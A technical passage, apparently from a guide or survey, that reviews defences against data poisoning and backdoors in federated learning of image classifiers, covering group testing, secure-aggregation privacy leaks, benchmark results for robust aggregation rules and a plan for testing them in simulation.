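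Two tests have four possible outcomes, too few to distinguish the six cases of no attacker or one attacker among five clients. Three groups would be enough if each client belonged to a different combination of them, as in {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4} and {3, 5}. But the server would then see the sum of only two updates. Every three-group design that tells five clients apart has this problem, because some combination of its sums always involves at most two clients.

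### Decoding the test results

With 15 clients there are 32,768 possible sets of attackers. The decoder avoids listing them by going through the clients one at a time and tracking which groups already contain an attacker. With m groups it has at most 2^m combinations to track, or 256 for eight groups. The work still doubles with every added group, which is why Xhemrishi and colleagues limit the method to fewer than about 50 clients.

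Two decoders can turn the probabilities into decisions. The count decoder estimates the number of attackers from the number of clean groups and flags that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. The threshold decoder flags a client when the evidence against it passes a threshold, chosen in advance through simulations to balance missed attackers against false alarms.

If only group 1 is flagged in the five-client example, the count decoder estimates one attacker and has to choose arbitrarily between clients 1 and 4. Flagging both would catch the attacker but could also exclude a benign client.

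### Choosing the groups

Larger groups hide each client better but are more likely to contain an attacker. With five attackers among 15 clients, a random group of two is free of attackers 43% of the time, a group of four 15% and a group of six 4%. If every group contains an attacker, the tests cannot identify any client as benign.

FedGT takes its assignment matrices from error-correcting codes, which are designed to locate a few errors from a few checks. The server sets a required privacy level and discards every matrix that doesn't meet it. For each remaining matrix, it calculates the largest number of attackers that keeps the chance of every group containing an attacker below a limit, such as 20%. It then picks the matrix with the highest number.

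By this standard, the five-client matrix supports only one attacker, because one attacker contaminates both groups with a probability of 20%, but two do so with a probability of 80%. For 15 clients, Xhemrishi and colleagues used eight groups of four, which support up to five attackers. For 30 clients, they used 12 groups of six, which support up to eight attackers.

### FedGT's results

In the main experiments, the server tested 15 clients once, early in training. Malicious clients had relabelled part of their data before training and otherwise followed the protocol. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, from the first version of *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023). Malicious clients labelled horses as deer in the targeted attack and shifted every label by one class in the untargeted attack.

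| Method | Horses classified as deer, 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | Accuracy, targeted attack, 5 attackers | Accuracy, untargeted attack, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.7 | 17.6 | 38.4 | 78.1 | 49.1 |
| RFA (geometric median) | 5.4 | 11.1 | 25.2 | 79.7 | 78.5 |
| FedGT, count decoder | 4.8 | 4.3 | 18.6 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
| FedGT, threshold decoder | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
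| Attackers known and removed | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 80.5 | 80.9 |

The threshold decoder nearly eliminated the targeted attack, but its false alarms lowered overall accuracy. Judging by the error scores in the 2025 version, it misclassified about four of the 15 clients on average in the targeted CIFAR-10 runs, while the count decoder misclassified between two and three. The group tests were wrong 9% of the time. RFA did better against five untargeted attackers, whose models lay far from the benign ones.

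The third dataset, ISIC2019, contains skin images from different imaging systems, so the clients' data varied widely. The attackers labelled melanomas as moles. With five attackers and no defence, the model mistook 39% of melanomas for moles. The threshold decoder reduced this to 18%, compared with 20% when the server removed exactly the attackers. FedGT had also removed benign clients whose unusual data pushed the model towards the same mistake. This came with a drop in average accuracy per class from 60% to 55%. On this dataset, 20% of the group tests were wrong.

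With 30 clients, six of them malicious, the threshold decoder came close to perfect removal of the malicious clients under the targeted attack. The testing round uses eight groups of four, which require 32 uploads instead of 15. This is about twice the usual communication, but it happens only once, while RFA needs about three times the usual communication in every round.

These results depend on each attacker behaving the same way in every group. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so a client in two groups could send a poisoned update to one and a normal update to the other. If client 2 in the five-client example poisoned only group 1, the server would clear client 2 and suspect clients 1 and 4. An attacker could also behave well in the testing round and attack afterwards. Xhemrishi and colleagues exclude such behaviour because they consider it unrealistic among large organisations.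 FedGT still worked when they tested it against attackers that relabelled their data in every round, but those attackers treated all groups the same.

### What overlapping sums reveal

Overlap between groups helps the decoder, but it can also let a curious server recover individual updates. If one group contains clients 1, 2 and 3 and another contains clients 1 to 4, the server can subtract the first sum from the second to get client 4's update.

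Xhemrishi and colleagues measure this risk by the smallest number of clients in any combination of the sums, not counting those whose updates cancel. If that number is r, they equate the privacy with that of secure aggregation among r clients. It is four in the 15-client design and six in the 30-client design. In the five-client example it is three, because subtracting one sum from the other still leaves four clients:

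(x_1 + x_2 + x_4) − (x_2 + x_3 + x_5) = x_1 + x_4 − x_3 − x_5

This measure ignores how unevenly a combination weights its members. A combination of two updates nearly reveals one of them if it gives the other a tiny weight, as So and colleagues point out. The problem is mild in the five-client example, since no combination gives one client more than twice the weight of every other.

The privacy guarantee has a larger gap when the server removes the flagged clients. If it removes only client 1 and then collects the sum of clients 2 to 5 from the same round, it can subtract group 2's sum to recover client 4's update. The guarantee covers the group sums but not this extra sum. Waiting until the next round to collect the extra sum helps only if the updates change enough in between.

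So and colleagues studied how this leak arises across rounds, even without group testing. Suppose clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 2 and 3 in the next, and clients 1 and 3 in a third. If their models barely change between rounds, adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives about twice client 1's model. With random selection of a fixed share of clients, the server can work out individual models after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients.

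To remedy this, they divide the clients into fixed batches whose members always take part together or not at all. In tests with 120 clients and 12 per round, batches of three, four or six gave almost the same accuracy as random selection when data was evenly distributed. They also proved that every scheme meeting their privacy standard must have this batch structure. This limits detection in the same way, because a server that only ever receives the sum of a batch cannot tell its members apart.

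### Disjoint clusters that change every round

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and reshuffles the clients constantly. Its protocol replaces the single server with several aggregators, fewer than a third of which may be malicious. The network is asynchronous, meaning that messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

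In each round, a public hash of the round number assigns the clients to new clusters, equal in size and disjoint, with one cluster per aggregator. Because the clusters do not overlap, subtracting one cluster's sum from another's does not isolate any one client's update. Reshuffling keeps a client from being stuck with an aggregator that ignores it.

A malicious aggregator could still request two sums from its own cluster that differ by one client. Unmasking a sum therefore requires help from more than two thirds of the aggregators. Any two groups that large share at least one honest aggregator, which refuses the second request.

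Each aggregator waits for more updates than it needs, then uses those from the clients it has included least often, without looking at the updates' contents. In a test with 1,500 clients, the fast half held the digits 0 to 4 and the slow half held 5 to 9. Accuracy was about 50% when the aggregator used the first updates to arrive and 98% when it chose the least-included clients.

The protocol does not look for malicious clients because it assumes that clients may crash but never cheat. Its clusters would also make detection difficult. Each client appears in at most one sum per round, so the server has no overlapping sums to compare. Each sum also covers many clients, 32 in the protocol's timing tests. If 5% of clients were malicious, only 19% of such sums would be free of attackers.

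Reshuffling creates overlap between rounds, which a server could use for a slower form of group testing. Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious, the clusters have five members and the tests are always right. An attacker's cluster fails every time, while a benign client shares a cluster with an attacker in about 19% of rounds. After five rounds, the chance that at least one benign client has failed every test is about 2%.

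The same five rounds give the server up to 96 independent sums of the 100 clients' updates, and a sixth round could give it enough to solve for every client's update if these barely changed between rounds. Del Pozzo and colleagues limit this leak by having each client add a little random noise, which accumulates in the cluster's sum. The noise also makes a poisoned sum harder to recognise.

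## Testing a selection rule before relying on it

An operator can test a selection rule in simulation before any real client joins. The operator splits a dataset among simulated clients, makes some of them malicious and trains the model using the rule. Unlike a server in real use, the operator knows which clients are malicious.

Published scores are a poor substitute for testing a selection rule. Raj and colleagues point out that studies use different datasets, data splits, attack settings and measures, which makes the methods hard to compare. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring pitfalls in their experiments. About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to attack even without much protection, and about 40% used simplistic attacks.

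### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | malicious updates kept / malicious updates received, in each round |
| Benign clients rejected | benign updates dropped / benign updates received, in each round |
| Error of the average | squared distance from the benign average / variance of the benign updates |
| Accuracy | on ordinary test data, with and without an attack |
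| Backdoor success | share of inputs containing the attacker's trigger that get the attacker's answer |
| Accuracy on rare data | for each class and each client, with the lowest value next to the mean |
| Server time | seconds per round at the size of the real model |

A rule that always drops f updates must reject some benign clients when there are fewer than f attackers. With 20 clients, f = 4 and two actual attackers, it has to drop at least two of the 18 benign clients, or 11%. With no attackers, it drops 20%. Only benign rejections above this minimum count as the rule's errors. For rules that weight updates instead of dropping them, the tester can measure the attackers' share of the total weight.

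The error of the average, divided by the benign variance, can be compared with the robustness coefficient κ. In the inside case of the seven-client example, the exact rules have an error of 1.0 and the benign variance is 1.6, so the ratio is 0.63, far below the proven limit of 4.44 for the smallest-variance rule. A low ratio in a test does not lower that limit, because the test may not include the worst possible list of updates.

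In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) measure backdoor success during and after an attack. They also report the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which its success rate exceeds a threshold such as 50%. With ten classes, guessing would give a success rate of 10%. A deployed server cannot measure any of this because it does not know the trigger.

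Chen and colleagues warn against judging by attack success in the final round alone, and also measure stability over time and the accuracy lost.

### Why detection rates mislead

A detection rate counts every mistake equally, but admitting one attacker can do more harm than rejecting several benign clients. Suppose F and G both send (1000, 1) in the seven-client example.

| Updates kept | Clients classified correctly | Error of the average |
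|---|---|---|
| A to E and F | 6 of 7 (86%) | 166.5 |
| D only | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1.41 |

The same problem occurs in training. In a round of 20 clients with one attacker, a server that accepts everyone classifies 95% of clients correctly. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation on CIFAR-10 and found that the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time, while ordinary accuracy was 83%.

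An average over rounds can also hide a failure, because a few rounds with a malicious majority can ruin a whole training run, as in the experiments of Malinovsky and colleagues. The tester should report the worst rounds as well as the mean.

Rejecting benign clients does the most harm when the rule drops the same ones every time, because the damage is then concentrated in a few classes, as in Bao and He's Multi-Krum tests.

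### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 defences under 15 attacks in their 2025 benchmark. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with even and uneven data, and two training procedures: FedSGD, in which a client sends a single gradient per round, and FedOpt, in which it trains for several passes before sending an update. This gives 2,040 combinations.

For the uneven data, each client's mix of classes came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. A smaller α leaves each client with fewer classes. All clients took part in every round, 50 for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10, of which four were malicious.

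Eight of the attacks were untargeted, and the other seven aimed to cause specific errors, mostly through backdoors. The table gives averages in percent over both procedures and both kinds of data. DnC is a spectral filter that checks for outliers in a random sample of the parameters.

| Rule | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
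|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Bucketing + Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

FLTrust, which needs trusted data on the server, had the highest accuracy of all 17 defences under untargeted attacks. But targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it about five times as often as against Krum or Multi-Krum. Krum and Multi-Krum were good at stopping targeted attacks, but they were less accurate than the plain average under untargeted attacks on MNIST. FLAME did reasonably well in all four columns but led in none.

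Bucketing did worse than the plain average throughout. The 20% share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10 was too high for bucketing to help Krum, which may explain the result on that dataset.

The ranking also changed with the training procedure. On uneven CIFAR-10 data under untargeted attacks, Multi-Krum reached 46.0% accuracy with FedSGD, while plain averaging reached 51.1%. With FedOpt, Multi-Krum reached 71.5% and plain averaging 56.8%. An operator who tested only with FedSGD, where clients send single gradients, would have rejected a rule that works well when clients train for several passes.

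In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Under targeted attacks, FLAME held up best, and FLTrust and DnC declined the most. At 48%, 24 of the 50 clients were attackers, which violates Krum's condition that n ≥ 2f + 3 for n clients and f attackers.

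Every defence did better on even than on uneven data under untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data.

A rule that fails completely against one attack can still have a high average accuracy across attacks. For example, a rule that keeps 80% accuracy under seven attacks and 10% under an eighth averages 71%. That is higher than the average of a rule that keeps 70% under all eight, but a real attacker would choose the eighth attack. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, avoids this problem by running every attack for each number of malicious clients and each level of data skew, then reporting the worst case.

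For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues combine two measures into one score:

score = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − (attack success rate)

The best defences, FLAME and Multi-Krum, scored about 1.75 out of a possible 2. A model with that score can have lost no accuracy but have a backdoor that works 25% of the time, or have no backdoor but have lost a quarter of its accuracy. Reporting accuracy and backdoor success rate separately is safer.

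Server time varied far more than accuracy. Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain average, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which inspects each client's model in detail before clustering, took 1,710,000 times as long. The plain average took very little time because the test used a small digit-recognition network. If averaging takes a millisecond, Multi-Krum finishes in well under a tenth of a second, but DeepSight needs almost half an hour per round.

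The benchmark does not cover exact search, MeanwO, CAF, nearest-neighbour mixing or absent clients, all of which may matter to an operator. Experiments in *BackFed* showed that some leading backdoor defences fail under realistic client participation, although older methods are still good enough in some conditions.

### How the benign clients train

Lachnit and Karame studied the training settings of the benign clients, which most tests leave fixed. They reviewed 15 published attacks and found that authors often chose these settings ad hoc. In the published setup for one attack, A3FL, the benign clients' learning rate (the size of their training steps) dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant rate, backdoor success after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, while ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

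The main experiments used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, with ten taking part in each round. Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 1,000 rounds without an attack, then 200 with one and 4,000 more afterwards. For four attacks, the table shows how many percentage points each change took off the highest backdoor success rate the attackers could reach.

| Change by the benign clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
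|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes over local data from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Examples per training step from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | – |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

The third row of the table has no figure for FCBA because the attack destabilised training at some of these settings. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, had little effect during the attack but shortened the backdoor's lifespan by 62% to 100%.

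Benign clients that take more or larger steps move the global model further, so they overwrite more of the backdoor. Raising momentum to 0.99 lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 24.8 points, but a learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same accuracy as 0.05 and much better resistance to the backdoor.

Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that shrinks by 0.1% per round, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, ten passes over the local data and 32 examples per step. They compared these settings with those in the original attack papers and let the attackers retune their own settings in response.

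In one comparison, the server used FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. The new settings lowered the success of A3FL from 95.0% to 72.8% during the attack and from 65.0% to 19.9% afterwards. They also cut the backdoor's lifespan from 994 rounds to 8, and ordinary accuracy did not change. When the server used no defence against Chameleon, the new settings lowered backdoor success from 72.3% to 12.3%, but accuracy also fell from 88.9% to 84.7%.

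The new settings require more computation from the clients than Lachnit and Karame suggest. They report that training reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247 and conclude that total computation hardly rises. But 164 rounds of ten passes make 1,640 passes over the local data, compared with 494 before, so a phone does more than three times as much work.

The study covers only image classification, with mildly uneven data (α = 0.9). On very uneven data, more local training may also increase the differences between benign models and make selection harder, so an operator should test the settings together with the rule. All benign clients need the same settings. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its own settings at random, training failed in four of six tests.

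A fair comparison starts with tuning the settings for the plain average without an attack. Each rule should then get the same amount of retuning, since Zhang and colleagues found that some defences need a lower learning rate on uneven data.

### Attackers who know the rule

Attackers who know the selection rule do much better than the fixed attacks in most tests. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, such attackers defeated FLAME with two malicious clients out of 20. Their backdoor worked 55.6% of the time with two clients and 98.3% with eight, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 80%. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, fixed targeted attacks by four clients out of 20 succeeded against FLAME only 17.9% of the time on the same dataset.

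Fenaux and colleagues propose combining a selection rule with fine-tuning. After aggregating the updates, the server trains the global model further on 2,000 clean examples, about as many as one client holds, and limits the length of each gradient. Selection works best against updates far from the benign average, while fine-tuning works best against backdoors that moved the model only a little. The combination is safe if every harmful update is either far enough away for the rule to catch or weak enough for fine-tuning to undo.

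Eight of the 20 clients in the test of the combination were malicious. Multi-Metrics scores each update by three kinds of distance to the others and averages the best-scoring 30%. The table gives percentages, and the uneven data has α = 0.5.

| Rule | Backdoor success, rule alone | Accuracy, rule alone | Backdoor success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning, uneven data | Accuracy with fine-tuning, uneven data |
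|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.3 | 80.1 | 13.7 | 74.9 | 12.6 | 70.1 |
| Krum | 99.98 | 79.9 | 26.9 | 76.0 | 19.9 | 73.3 |
| Multi-Metrics | 99.3 | 78.6 | 35.5 | 79.6 | 37.9 | 74.3 |

Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, meaning that the backdoor worked less than half of the time. A backdoor that works on more than a third of its inputs could still be a serious problem. FLAME with fine-tuning brought the backdoor's success rate close to the level of guessing but lost about five points of accuracy on evenly distributed data.

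The choice of rule matters, because the same fine-tuning failed with other rules. Two malicious clients defeated fine-tuning combined with a median-of-means rule, and four defeated fine-tuning combined with clipping alone. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap. Their evidence is experimental, so a better attack could still find a gap.

The server cannot measure backdoor success, so it needs another way to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues found that it can keep the model version with the highest accuracy on ordinary data. In all 12 cases they checked, this was also the most accurate version with a backdoor success rate below 50%.

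### A test plan in numbers

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deployment. A consortium of organisations has up to about 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. A service that runs on phones has thousands to billions of clients, and only a tiny fraction take part in any one round. The two kinds need different tests, and the numbers below are a starting point for each.

| Setting | Consortium | Service on many devices |
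|---|---|---|
| Registered clients | 10 and 20 | 1,000 |
| Clients per round | all | 10, 20 and 50 |
| Malicious clients | 0, 10%, 20% and 30% | 0, 1% and 5% |
| Limit f the server prepares for | 3 and 6 | 4, 6 and 10 |
| Data skew | even, α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 | even, α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 |
| Clients holding one rare class | 2, then f + 1 | 1% of clients |
| Repeated runs | 5 | 5 |

If 5% of the service's clients are malicious, setting f to 4, 6 and 10 for rounds of 10, 20 and 50 clients keeps the chance that any of 100 rounds includes more than f malicious clients below 1%. Smaller rounds have a weaker guarantee, because the smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which is 2.0 with 10 clients per round, 0.75 with 20 and 0.33 with 50.

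The tester should fix which clients are malicious and sample each round's participants at random. Seven of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame reviewed instead placed a malicious client in rounds at a fixed frequency, in some cases every round. Such assumptions can be far from practice. Chen and colleagues show that if a server samples 10 of 100 clients, about 70 of the 100 must be malicious for 99% of rounds to contain at least four attackers.

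Simulations that sample clients at random may miss rare events. With 5% malicious clients and ten clients sampled per round, fewer than 2% of 300-round simulations would contain a round without a benign majority. The tester can insert such a round by hand and check whether the model recovers.

Each combination of client count and data skew needs a run without an attack and runs with several kinds of attack, such as sign flipping, ALIE, Min-Max, mimic and a backdoor. For the consortium, this makes 2 client counts × 3 skews × (1 + 3 attacker shares × 5 attacks) = 96 settings, or 480 training runs per rule with five repeats. Running each setting once at n = 20 takes 48 runs and can eliminate weak rules. The remaining rules should also be tested against an attacker who knows the rule, and once with f + 1 attackers.

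The comparison should include these baselines:

- The plain average.
- The average of the benign clients only, which the tester can compute and which shows the best result to hope for.
- Exact search for the smallest variance. With 20 clients and f = 6 there are only 38,760 groups. If exact search does no better than the fast rule, the score is the weak point and more computing will not help.
- A model trained only on the server's trusted data, if the rule uses any.

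Five repeats can detect only large differences between rules. If results have a standard deviation of two points across runs, the difference between two rules' averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Each repeat should use a new initial model, data split and set of malicious clients, and every rule should be tested on the same five draws.

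During real training the server no longer knows who is malicious, but several signs of failure remain visible:

- The rule drops the same client again and again. If it drops 6 of 20 clients at random each round, the chance that any client is dropped in 14 or more of 20 rounds is about 0.5%. Such a client is either an attacker or has unusual data, and the operator should find out which.
- Accuracy on a test set falls suddenly and has not recovered ten rounds later.
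- The aggregated update is several times longer than in recent rounds.
- Several kept updates are almost identical, although the clients should hold different data.
- Overall accuracy rises while accuracy on a rare class stays flat.
- A round has too few clients for the rule's own condition.

A backdoor may produce none of these signs, so the operator should repeat the simulation with a planted backdoor whenever the model, the number of clients or the training settings change.
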